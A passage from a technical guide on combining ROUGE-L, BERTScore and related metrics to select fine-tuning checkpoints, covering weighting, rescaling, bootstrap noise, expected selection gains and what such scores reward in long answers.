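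A translation test by Zhang and colleagues also gives no sign that one kind of score is strong where the other is weak. They built artificial translation systems by mixing the outputs of real ones, and checked how often each score's top choice was also the best by human ratings. BLEU succeeded 89.4% of the time for German to English, 33.8% for Czech and 26.5% for Turkish. The figures for YiSi-1, an embedding score, were 89.6%, 35.2% and 28.5%. These rates are similar, but that doesn't prove the two scores failed on the same trials.

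In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language* (2020), choosing summary sentences by both ROUGE-L and BERTScore worked barely better than choosing by either alone. The system generated 64 candidates for each sentence and kept one. Choosing by ROUGE-L raised the finished summaries' ROUGE-L from 19.16 to 21.47, choosing by BERTScore raised it to 21.36, and using both raised it to 21.50. The 0.03 gain over ROUGE-L alone probably overstates the benefit of combining them, because the researchers tried every combination of four criteria and reported only the best.

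### The e-ViL formula

The best-documented combination of scores for explanations comes from *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that answer a question about an image and then explain the answer. People evaluated the finished models, at a cost of $108 to $117 per model and dataset. That was affordable for a final comparison but not for choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. The search covered three batch sizes, three learning rates and three ways of combining the training losses, so human evaluation of all 27 configurations would have cost about $3,000 for one model on one dataset.

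Kayser and colleagues used automatic scores instead. They first combined four scores that compare words or phrases with the reference:

$$N = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{\text{ROUGE-L}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{SPICE}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{CIDEr}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{METEOR}}}.$$

METEOR matches stems and synonyms as well as identical words, CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the texts mention. The final score combined $N$ with BERTScore F1:

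$$S = \frac{2 \cdot N \cdot \text{BERTScore}}{N + \text{BERTScore}}.$$

Both steps use the harmonic mean, which Kayser and colleagues chose because it emphasizes the weaker scores. They describe the formula as a way to choose hyperparameters, although in one table caption they write more broadly that it selected "the best model during validation". They tuned the hyperparameters on VQA-X and reused them on the other two datasets.

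The published results let readers compare the formula with human judgement, at least for finished models. On two of the three datasets, the formula and the human judges both ranked Kayser and colleagues' own model, e-UG, first. On the third, VCR, which asks for commonsense reasoning about film scenes, the formula gave 34.8 to an older model, FME, and 27.6 to e-UG, but the judges preferred e-UG by 65.1 to 58.5. The two models had nearly the same BERTScore (79.4 for FME and 79.0 for e-UG) and ROUGE-L (22.7 and 22.5). FME's lead under the formula came from METEOR (17.3 against 11.8) and especially from SPICE (24.2 against 12.6).

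Part of this disagreement may arise because the two models' averages cover different questions. Kayser and colleagues scored an explanation only if the model had answered the question correctly, which FME did for 49% of the VCR questions and e-UG for 70%. FME's questions may well be easier. Similarly, if accuracy improves during a training run, later checkpoints are scored on harder questions, and their average explanation score can fall even though the model is getting better.

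*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (2023), which reused the e-ViL scores, dealt with this by comparing models on the 770 questions that all had answered correctly. Kayser and colleagues had rejected this approach because the choice of questions then depends on the weakest model. Their own overall score multiplies the explanation score by the answer accuracy, which amounts to scoring every explanation of a wrong answer as zero. On this overall score, e-UG beats FME on VCR after all, by 19.3 to 17.0.

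### Four kinds of average

There are four common ways to combine the overlap score $x_t$ and the embedding score $y_t$ of checkpoint $t$ into one number.

A weighted average uses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and $w = 0.5$ gives the plain mean:

$$M_t = w\,x_t + (1-w)\,y_t.$$

The harmonic mean of the two scores is

$$H_t = \frac{2\,x_t\,y_t}{x_t + y_t}.$$

A standardized average first converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a checkpoint lies above or below the run's average. With means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ across the checkpoints, the sum is

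$$Z_t = \frac{x_t - \bar{x}}{s_x} + \frac{y_t - \bar{y}}{s_y}.$$

A rank average ignores the size of the differences. It gives the best checkpoint on each score rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average rank:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{rank}_x(t) + \text{rank}_y(t)}{2}.$$

The choice between them can affect which checkpoint ranks first. Here are invented scores for three checkpoints, with the best value in each column in bold.

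| Checkpoint | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Plain mean | Harmonic mean | Sum of z-scores | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.351 | −2.16 | 3 |
| B | **0.27** | 0.872 | **0.571** | **0.412** | 0.60 | **1.5** |
| C | 0.25 | **0.884** | 0.567 | 0.390 | **1.56** | **1.5** |

B scores highest with the plain and harmonic means, C scores highest with the z-scores, and the ranks produce a tie. The only result common to all four methods is that A is the worst, which was already clear because A is last on both scores.

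### Spread matters as much as weight

The plain mean seems to give ROUGE-L and BERTScore an equal say. If anything, BERTScore looks more important, because its values are over three times as large. But a high value that all the checkpoints share has no effect on the choice. Only differences count, and for B and C the difference in the weighted average is

$$M_B - M_C = 0.020\,w - 0.012\,(1-w).$$

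At equal weights, B's lead on ROUGE-L outweighs C's lead on BERTScore. C wins only if BERTScore has a weight above 0.625.

A score's influence on a weighted average is generally its weight times its spread across the checkpoints. The standard deviation here is 0.0205 for ROUGE-L and 0.0062 for BERTScore, so ROUGE-L has 3.3 times the influence when the two are weighted equally. For equal influence, BERTScore would need a weight of 0.77 and ROUGE-L a weight of 0.23.

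The harmonic mean makes the imbalance worse, so BERTScore is very unlikely to affect the result. A small change in ROUGE-L affects the mean $(y/x)^2$ times as much as an equal change in BERTScore. At typical values of 0.25 and 0.875, that ratio is about 12, and this adds to the effect of the difference in spread. Even a perfect BERTScore of 1 would raise C's harmonic mean only to 0.40, still below B's 0.412.

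ROUGE-L and BERTScore differ in scale, which weakens the case for the harmonic mean in the e-ViL formula. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. This makes sense for precision and recall, which are proportions of the same kind, so a low value indicates a real deficiency. But ROUGE-L is usually lower than BERTScore because exact matches are rarer than similar vectors, so the harmonic mean penalizes the model for a difference between the metrics. On VQA-X, RVT ranked second of four models by both human judgment and BERTScore, but its low n-gram scores put it last under the combined formula.

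Real summarization results show a similar difference in spread. *Warmup Generations* (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning the same small model. On a 100-point scale, the better one scored 0.45 points higher on ROUGE-1 and 0.36 higher on ROUGE-L, but only 0.10 higher on BERTScore. With a larger model, the differences were 0.46, 0.46 and 0.06. An equal average of ROUGE-L and BERTScore would have depended mostly on ROUGE-L. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing their summarization checkpoints by BERTScore alone, which makes clear which score decided the choice but gives up any protection a second score might offer.

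In *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) chose checkpoints for a model that builds a summary by selecting sentences from a news article. They scored each checkpoint by adding ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the percentage of summary sentences that directly follow one another in the article, which they used as a measure of coherence. They preferred a simple sum because it left no extra weights to tune, but the sum still weights the scores implicitly, since it counts overlap three times and BERTScore once.

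They then varied the weight on the coherence measure from 0.05 to 5 to see which checkpoint each weight would select. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, every weight from 0.5 upward selected the same checkpoint. On the test set, this checkpoint scored 15.2 points higher on the coherence measure than the one selected at 0.05, but 0.5 lower on ROUGE-1 and 0.4 lower on BERTScore. The four text-similarity scores fell by 1.8 points in total. The coherence gain outweighs that loss at a weight of 1, but at 0.05 it counts for only 0.76 points, so the similarity scores determine the choice.

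The term that dominated the sum because of its spread wasn't a reliable guide to quality, either. On the same dataset, the coherence measure rose from 46.1% for the original model to 72.8% for the new one, while human ratings of coherence barely changed, from 3.29 to 3.28 out of 5. The raters found the new summaries slightly more relevant and consistent with the article, though.

### Chance-level scores and rescaling

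BERTScore usually varies so little because even unrelated texts get high scores. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) measured this for explanations of why a news text is or isn't propaganda by pairing each reference explanation with a random reference in the same language. The average BERTScore of these random pairs was 0.58 in Arabic and 0.63 in English. Their fine-tuned models scored 0.66 and 0.72, only about 0.09 above the random pairs in each language. An English model without fine-tuning scored 0.66, which is 0.03 above the random pairs.

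Some of the similarity between random pairs is real, because all the explanations discuss propaganda. This shared topic makes the pairs a more useful baseline for checkpoint selection than random sentences from the web. A developer can compute the same kind of baseline for any validation set by shuffling the reference answers and scoring them against the originals.

Baseline rescaling, a software option, keeps the checkpoints' BERTScores in the same order, but it can change which checkpoint has the highest combined score because it stretches the differences between BERTScores. With a baseline of 0.83, it multiplies those differences by 5.9. The BERTScores of B and C become 0.247 and 0.318, and their plain means become 0.259 and 0.284, so C now wins. C also wins on the harmonic mean.

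Dividing by the maximum is less effective. *MSSR* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, divides each task's score by the highest value it reached during the same run before averaging, so that a task with large numbers doesn't dominate the average. This barely widens BERTScore's narrow range, because dividing values between 0.870 and 0.884 by 0.884 leaves them all between 0.98 and 1. In the example, B would still win, by 0.993 to 0.963.

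BERTScore doesn't always have the smaller spread. In Kmainasi and colleagues' results, fine-tuning raised BERTScore and BLEU by nearly the same amount in English (0.061 and 0.068), but in Arabic it raised BERTScore by 0.282 and BLEU by 0.100. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered every Arabic question in English, and its BERTScore of 0.38 was well below chance. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for retrained variants of e-UG. On one dataset, a variant reached 92% of the original's BERTScore but only 44% of its METEOR. The spread therefore has to be measured for the checkpoints being compared.

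### Problems with standardizing and ranking

Z-scores give both scores the same spread, so equal weights give them equal influence. However, a checkpoint's result then depends on which other checkpoints are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds an early checkpoint D with a ROUGE-L of 0.24 and a BERTScore of 0.800, perhaps because many of its answers are in the wrong format. D has no chance of winning, but it increases the standard deviation of BERTScore from 0.006 to 0.033, so C's lead over B on that score shrinks in z-score terms. The sums become 1.86 for B and 1.11 for C, and B wins.

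A developer can prevent this by using fixed standard deviations from an earlier, similar run. Excluding obviously broken checkpoints also works if the developer sets the rule for excluding them before seeing the scores.

Standardizing can also amplify noise. If the checkpoints' BERTScores differ by only 0.0005, purely by chance, z-scores give these differences as much influence as real differences in ROUGE-L. Equal influence makes sense only if the two scores are about equally informative. When choosing checkpoints for an automatic translation metric, *MetricX-24* (2024) gave a weight of 3/4 to the metric's accuracy at comparing individual translations and 1/4 to its accuracy at comparing whole systems. The system-level accuracy varied more, and its lower weight kept a rare spike from deciding the choice.

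Ranks don't depend on scale, and an extreme value can't dominate them, but they ignore the size of every difference. B and C tied because each beat the other on one score, and they would still have tied if C had led by 0.1 on BERTScore. Such ties are common with two scores and a few checkpoints.

Ranking the checkpoints separately on each question gives a finer result. Colombo and colleagues rank the systems on each text and add up the ranks, a method closely related to the Borda count used in elections. With 300 questions and two scores, each checkpoint gets 600 ranks instead of two. A single disastrous answer can lower a checkpoint by only a few places on one question, and exact ties become unlikely. However, a checkpoint with many tiny advantages can rank above one whose answers are usually almost as good and occasionally much better.

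The Kemeny consensus, another method from voting theory, selects the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise comparisons in the original rankings. It doesn't help when there are only two overall rankings. Any order must disagree with at least one of them wherever they conflict, so each original ranking already has the fewest possible disagreements.

### Adding a score that makes different mistakes

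If shared errors limit what averaging can achieve, it is more promising to combine BERTScore with a metric that measures something other than similarity. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another. A good answer and its reference should imply each other. "Salt raises the freezing point" and "salt lowers the freezing point" are similar but contradictory, which gives an inference model a basis for separating them that a similarity score lacks.

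Chen and Eger tested this by checking whether a score rated a paraphrase of the reference above a near-copy with an error, such as a changed number or an added "not". BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance. Combining existing scores with inference scores made them 15% to 30% more robust to such errors and improved their results on standard benchmarks by 5% to 30%. The tests used translations and news summaries, so the gains may be smaller for long technical explanations. They are still much larger than the gain from adding ROUGE-L to BERTScore in the cross-lingual summarization experiment, which fits the condition that averaging helps only when the scores make different errors.

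### Fixing the rule in advance

The three-checkpoint example has no objectively correct winner. The plain mean selects B, while baseline rescaling or z-scores select C, so a developer could choose the formula that favors their preferred checkpoint and still sound reasonable in a report. The developer should therefore fix the formula and weights, along with the software settings, before seeing the run's scores. An earlier run can supply the standard deviations and show whether BERTScore varies enough to be useful.

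A simple alternative is to make one score the main criterion and use the other as a safeguard. For example, the developer could keep the checkpoint with the highest BERTScore among those whose ROUGE-L is within 0.02 of the best. This rule would choose C. The 0.02 margin is still arbitrary, but it is easy to interpret as the amount of overlap the developer is willing to lose.

Combined scores are also easier to defend when they are used only to catch failures. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a project that builds a collection of chemistry papers, includes an optional check that flags generated summaries with a low average of ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore. In its examples, a failing summary has a ROUGE-Lsum of 5.89 and a passing one has 46.75. Almost any sensible weights would separate those two, whereas the choice between B and C depends on the second or third decimal place.

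Whatever the rule for combining them, the separate scores should appear next to the combined one for every checkpoint. Kayser and colleagues published all the component scores in their formula, so readers can see that FME's lead on VCR came mainly from SPICE and METEOR. For a training run, the separate scores show whether the winning checkpoint led on both or won through a large gain on one. If ROUGE-L and BERTScore favor different checkpoints, reading 20 or 30 answers from each is likely to be more informative than trying another average.

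## Running the selection: validation data, noise and expected gain

Once the developer has fixed the formula, running the selection is mostly routine. The gain is harder to predict because checkpoints from one run usually score close together, a few hundred questions give imprecise scores, and a small lead in text similarity may have little to do with quality.

### The procedure

1. Split the questions by source before training. Datasets often contain several rewordings of one question. If one is in the training set and another in the validation set, a checkpoint can score well by remembering the answer. Chang and colleagues had 305 validation examples for grade-school maths but only 244 distinct source questions, so they kept all the versions of a question on the same side of the split. The test set needs the same separation. They also searched it for near-copies of the fine-tuning questions,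 by comparing runs of 13 characters.
2. Fix the prompt, the maximum answer length, the decoding method and the score settings. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives each checkpoint one repeatable answer per question. If the deployed model will sample its words at random, it is better to sample several answers per question and average their scores.
3. Have every checkpoint answer every validation question. Include the last checkpoint, because keeping it costs nothing and the selection has to improve on it.
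4. Score the answers and save the score of each one, not only the averages. This is quick even for BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 pairs of sentences a second on one consumer graphics card, a rate at which 3,000 answers take 16 seconds. Paragraphs take longer.
5. Compare the leading checkpoint with the last one and with its closest rivals by a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much of a lead could be chance.
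6. If the lead is within the noise, apply a tie rule written down before the scores came in.
7. Measure the chosen checkpoint and the last one on the untouched test questions, with a measure that played no part in the choice. People's judgements of whether the answers are right are the best option.

### Telling a lead from noise

Suppose checkpoint B averages 0.27 on ROUGE-L over 300 questions and checkpoint C averages 0.25. The paired bootstrap subtracts C's score from B's on each question, then draws a random sample of 300 from these differences, allowing repeats, and averages it. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the averages form an interval for B's true lead. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval runs from about 0.009 to 0.031, so the lead is probably real.

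Pairing matters because some questions are hard for every checkpoint, so the checkpoints' scores are correlated. In this example, each checkpoint's scores might have a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two checkpoints. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would widen the interval until it almost reached zero.

If the validation set contains rewordings of the same question, the bootstrap should draw each question together with all its rewordings, since five versions of one question carry less information than five different questions. If the combined score uses z-scores or ranks, the program has to recompute them in every draw.

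The interval is also valid only if the developer decided to compare B and C before seeing any scores. The top score among ten checkpoints is usually partly luck, so the interval for that checkpoint looks better than it should. To account for this, the developer can rerun the whole selection in each draw and count how often each checkpoint comes first. A checkpoint that comes first in 90% of the draws is a stable choice, but if three checkpoints each come first in about a third, they are tied for practical purposes.

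A sensible default for ties is to keep the last checkpoint, for reasons given in the validation study below. A developer who worries that extra epochs will damage other abilities, as they did in O'Neill and colleagues' customer-support runs, might keep the earliest tied checkpoint instead. A direct test of correctness would break ties better than either rule.

### Measuring the chosen checkpoint

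Chang and colleagues measured how misleading it is to choose a checkpoint and report its accuracy on the same questions. For each of 75 runs, they randomly split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. On the half used for choosing, the picked checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the last one. On the other half, it was 0.05 points more accurate, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

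Testing on new questions removes that kind of luck but not the metric's own biases. If ROUGE-L gives higher scores to a certain phrasing, a checkpoint chosen by ROUGE-L will tend to use that phrasing on the test questions too, and will score well whether or not its answers are better. The machine translation paper *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this metric interference. It distinguishes direct interference, where a metric is used to pick among finished outputs, from indirect interference, where a metric influences the model's weights, and predicts that direct interference will distort evaluation more. Choosing a checkpoint resembles indirect interference.

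The usual remedy is to report a different metric, but this only helps if the second metric has different biases. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared five translation metrics with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of systems. The five included BLEU, a metric based on character sequences, an embedding score and a trained neural model. Even so, more than half of the wrong decisions based on any one metric were common to all five. Choosing by ROUGE-L and reporting BERTScore therefore only partly solves the problem. Grading 100 test answers from the chosen checkpoint and 100 from the last one is slower but much more informative.

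### What more validation data buys

Chang and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between checkpoints a validation set can recover. Their main experiment covered 60 maths runs, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. They kept the checkpoints and test questions fixed and chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on 32, 64, 128 or 256 validation examples, or on the full set of 305 to 313. They repeated this with 200 random orderings of the examples. For comparison, they also chose checkpoints by validation loss on the same examples.

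They then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions. They fixed the whole protocol before training, and the choice of checkpoints before looking at the 4,000 test questions. In a third experiment, they reused 12 maths runs with a larger validation set of 1,024 distinct questions. The table gives the gains in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Runs | Full validation set | Full set compared with 32 examples | Compared with choosing by loss | Compared with keeping the last checkpoint |
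|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 maths runs | 305–313 | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| 12 commonsense runs | 1,024 | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| 12 maths runs, larger set | 1,024 | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

More validation data helped in all three experiments, and choosing by accuracy clearly beat choosing by loss in the first two. But none of the experiments showed a clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. In the main experiment, choosing by loss scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint, which accounts for nearly all of accuracy's 0.71-point advantage over loss. Kaur and colleagues' run showed the same pattern.

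With only 32 validation examples, the chosen checkpoint was on average 0.31 points less accurate than the last one, though the interval included zero. The deficit shrank steadily, to 0.17 points with 128 examples and 0.07 with 256. Small validation sets may therefore do slight harm, because they can lead the developer to replace a good default, the last checkpoint, with one that scored well by chance. Removing duplicate versions of the source questions didn't change the overall pattern.

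Selection may still be useful even though the interval includes zero. The averages also combine gains and losses, since choosing by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 maths configurations and did worse in 10. Still, the main result makes an average gain of much more than a third of a point unlikely in runs like these. Their learning rate fell steadily towards the end of training, which probably helped the last checkpoint by making the final updates small. Selection is more useful where late checkpoints sometimes fail badly, as in the household-task experiments with retrieval, because it protects against using one of them.

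The validation score in these experiments also matched the test measure unusually well. Both were the share of exactly correct final answers, so the main source of error was the limited number of questions. A developer who uses ROUGE-L to choose a checkpoint for writing explanations also faces a second source of error, because a higher ROUGE-L doesn't always mean a better explanation. Estimating the size of this second error requires other evidence.

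Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no reference answers. It favors the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints. With the full maths set, this rule scored 0.85 points higher than choosing by loss, but its gain over the last checkpoint was again unclear, at 0.15 points. The rule can't be applied directly to long explanations, because two checkpoints almost never produce the same paragraph.

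### The expected gain from choosing the best of k checkpoints

A simple model shows how much an imperfect score can achieve. Let $q$ be a checkpoint's true quality, for example the percentage of its explanations that an expert would accept, and let $s$ be its validation score. Assume that $q$ and $s$ are jointly normal across checkpoints with correlation $r$, and write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for their means and standard deviations. The expected quality of a checkpoint with score $s$ is then

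$$E[q \mid s] = \mu_q + r\,\sigma_q\,\frac{s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The fraction on the right is the score in standard deviations above the average. The selection rule picks the checkpoint for which it is largest. If the $k$ checkpoints are independent, its average value for the pick is $m_k$, the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal variables. The expected gain is therefore

$$E[\text{gain}] = r\,\sigma_q\,m_k.$$

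For 10 checkpoints, $m_k$ is 1.54. If the correlation is 0.3 and quality has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the expected gain is $0.3 \times 1 \times 1.54 = 0.46$ points. With a correlation of 1, it would be 1.54 points.

The formula gives the gain over a randomly picked checkpoint, which is easier to beat than the last checkpoint. If the last checkpoint is usually half a point better than the run's average, a choice that gains 0.46 points does slightly worse than just using the last checkpoint. The score would need a correlation of about 0.32 to break even.

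The expected gain grows slowly with the number of checkpoints saved. The value of $m_k$ is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. In practice the gain grows even more slowly, because neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model and so aren't independent attempts.

The formula also separates the noise from having few validation questions from the error due to ROUGE-L being an imperfect measure of quality. Suppose that with unlimited validation questions the checkpoints' average ROUGE-L scores would have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.3 with quality. With the same question-level noise as in the bootstrap example, the correlation falls to 0.28 with 300 questions and 0.19 with 32, and the expected gains are 0.43 and 0.29 points. Going from 32 to 300 questions is worthwhile, but going from 300 to 30,000 adds only 0.03 points, because more questions make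 the ROUGE-L averages more precise without making ROUGE-L a better measure of quality.

A gain of this size is also hard to confirm. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of questions, distinguishing a 0.46-point difference from noise would require grading both checkpoints' answers to about 18,000 test questions. Few projects can grade that many long explanations. A test of 100 or 200 answers can reveal a bad choice, but it can't show that a good choice was slightly better than the default.

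### Why published correlations don't supply r

The correlation in the formula has to hold between checkpoints of one run, which published figures usually don't measure. For translation from Czech to English, Zhang and colleagues report that BERTScore F1 has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with human ratings of whole systems, but a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.40 with ratings of single translations. These two kinds of correlation aren't on quite the same scale. Large differences in quality between systems built by different teams raise the system figure. Errors in scoring single translations lower the other figure, but they partly cancel when scores are averaged over hundreds of questions. Either figure could be far from the correlation across ten checkpoints of one run.

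Estimating $r$ from one run isn't practical either. Even if people graded ten checkpoints perfectly and the observed correlation was 0.3, its 95% interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.78. A developer would need to combine results from many similar runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested model selection more directly with the artificial translation systems described earlier. For each language pair, they drew 100 of 10,000 such systems at random, checked whether the metric's top choice also had the highest human rating, and repeated the draw 100,000 times. A random pick would succeed 1% of the time.

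| Translation into English from | Hit rate, BLEU | Hit rate, BERTScore F1 | Correlation of BERTScore F1 with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80.3% | 82.4% | 0.998 |
| Estonian | 75.6% | 76.9% | 0.989 |
| Chinese | 65.8% | 67.3% | 0.981 |
| Finnish | 46.1% | 50.1% | 0.983 |
| Russian | 22.8% | 26.2% | 0.985 |
| Czech | 13.4% | 17.5% | 0.978 |
| Turkish | 9.5% | 14.2% | 0.760 |

The earlier success rates for BLEU and YiSi-1 in this experiment are higher than these hit rates. The earlier rates appear to be mean reciprocal ranks, a more lenient measure that gives half credit when the metric's top choice is second best, a third when it is third best, and so on.

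Chinese, Finnish, Russian and Czech all have correlations of about 0.98, but their hit rates range from 67% down to 18%. A miss may do little harm, since the second-best of 100 similar systems can be almost as good as the best. But if scores and ratings were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.978 should produce a hit more than half the time. The much lower rate for Czech suggests that the metric is better at separating good systems from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

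Mathur and colleagues found the same weakness in another year's translation competition. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were far worse than the rest. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 with those two included and 0.81 without them. For a metric that compares the translation with the original sentence instead of a reference, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Any metric can separate systems that bad from the rest, and this made the metric look reliable. An early checkpoint that writes half its answers in the wrong format would inflate a correlation computed within a training run in the same way.

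When Mathur and colleagues looked at only four neighboring systems at a time, the correlations became erratic. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. They attribute much of this to chance, because four systems of similar quality are too few to measure a correlation. But a developer choosing among the last four checkpoints of a run is also comparing four systems of similar quality.

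They also compared differences in BLEU with human ratings. When one system had a statistically significant lead of up to 3 points on the 100-point scale, the human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. For leads of 3 to 5 points, this was true of about a quarter. A significant bootstrap result therefore shows that the difference in score is real, but not that anyone would notice a difference in the answers.

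For summaries, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how well ROUGE-1 agrees with human raters when systems have similar scores. Across all pairs of systems, its Kendall rank correlations with two sets of human ratings were 0.45 and 0.73, which means that ROUGE-1 and the raters put about 73% and 87% of pairs in the same order. For pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points of each other, a cutoff chosen because recent papers typically claimed improvements of about that size, the correlations dropped to 0.08 and 0.0, so ROUGE-1 ordered these pairs about as well as chance.

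BERTScore did better, with a correlation of 0.42 on the closest 20% of pairs in one dataset, compared with 0.77 over all pairs. At 0.42, it still ordered about 71% of the close pairs correctly. This estimate is rough because 20% of the pairs from 16 systems is only 24 pairs, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that the human ratings may be too noisy to separate similar systems.

Neighboring checkpoints often differ by half a ROUGE point. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for planning, based on evidence from summaries and translations, but it could easily be too high if the checkpoints are all good and similar. It could also be too low if the run includes an undertrained or damaged checkpoint, and text-similarity scores are most useful for detecting those.

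### What happens under stronger optimization

Choosing among ten checkpoints optimizes the score only weakly. Under stronger optimization, cases where the score and quality disagree matter more, because searching for high scores finds them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries of the same text and the highest-scoring one is kept. Human labelers compared the results with reference summaries. Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with reward models trained on human comparisons. Under the expected-gain formula, more candidates always help as long as $r$ is positive, so the early peak means that the correlation doesn't stay positive among the highest-scoring summaries.

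The same experiments suggest that ROUGE becomes less useful as models improve. When labelers compared two summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. For summaries from a better model, trained on human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Using the score as a training reward optimizes for it even more strongly than using it to choose checkpoints, since every update pushes the model towards higher scores. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards. They trained with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They started from models already trained to follow instructions, and had GPT-4 grade long answers from 1 to 5 before and after training.

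| Model | Before | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| 3 billion parameters | 3.59 | 3.37 | 3.49 |

All four trained models got lower grades than the models they started from. On 150 prompts graded by humans, however, the larger model averaged 3.21 before training, 3.31 after training on ROUGE-L and 3.23 after training on BERTScore. Four of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Differences this small could be noise, so the safest reading is that the rewards did the larger model little good or harm. Its answers did become more repetitive after training on ROUGE-L, with the share of repeated word pairs rising from 4.7% to 8.6%.

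*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result with BLEU. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with BLEU on 5,000 prompts and tested on four benchmarks of general instructions, with a language model as judge. Its average score rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with a learned reward model and 40.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. One human annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answers at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of comparisons, and a second did so in 52.5%. The BLEU version also did better on an automatic check of factual claims on two of three datasets, with no clear difference on the third. Smaller trials with BERTScore and with a harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE gave similar results to BLEU.

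The two projects differed in at least two ways that could explain the contrast. *BLEUBERI* started with models that had not yet been through full instruction training, so imitating a good reference could teach them a lot about format and completeness. Li and colleagues started with models that already had those skills. The references also differed. A third of the datasets Li and colleagues used came from a Reddit forum, and they describe many of its answers as possibly low-quality or wrong. Neither project tested the two explanations separately, but both explanations fit the idea that similarity to a reference is a good target only while the reference is better than what the model already writes.

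*BLEUBERI* also directly tests how reference quality affects BLEU. On 889 prompts with human preferences between two answers, BLEU agreed with people more than 72% of the time when a strong model wrote the reference. With a reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always preferring the longer answer. With five references per prompt, it reached 74.2%. Agreement was poor for maths and reasoning prompts, which are closer to technical explanations than most of the others. For checkpoint selection, this suggests spending some of the budget on better references, or on a second reference per question, before adding hundreds more questions.

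Selection comes closer to these stronger forms of optimization when the developer uses one score to choose both the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. The e-ViL hyperparameter search covered 27 configurations. If each had produced ten checkpoints and the same formula had chosen among all 270, the expected maximum $m_k$ would have risen from 1.54 to about 2.8. That is still mild compared with training on the score, but the winner would be more likely to have been chosen because of luck or a quirk of the metric. A developer can reduce this risk by using the score to discard the clearly worse configurations and then grading a sample of answers from the few that remain.

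## What the scores reward in long answers

Ten knowledgeable people asked why most boats are white might talk about heat, the price of paint, fading or visibility at sea. If the reference answer covers heat and a checkpoint's answer covers fading, both can be right but share little except "boats", "white" and many common words. Answers vary much less in translation and summarization, the tasks these scores were designed for, because the source text limits what the output can say.

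### Many valid answers and few references

*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) collected human ratings of correctness from eleven datasets and measured how well automatic scores correlated with them. With one reference per item, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.61 for sentences describing a table of data, 0.38 for captions of photographs, and 0.20 for answers to questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. BERTScore's correlations were 0.61, 0.34 and 0.06. How open-ended the task is isn't the only influence, since both scores also did badly on translated sentences (0.17 and 0.21).

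More references help only if they cover the answers a model is likely to give. Using all the available captions instead of one raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.49 for ROUGE-L and from 0.34 to 0.47 for BERTScore. For the questions about photographs, the correlation stayed at 0.20 for ROUGE-L and only reached 0.10 for BERTScore.

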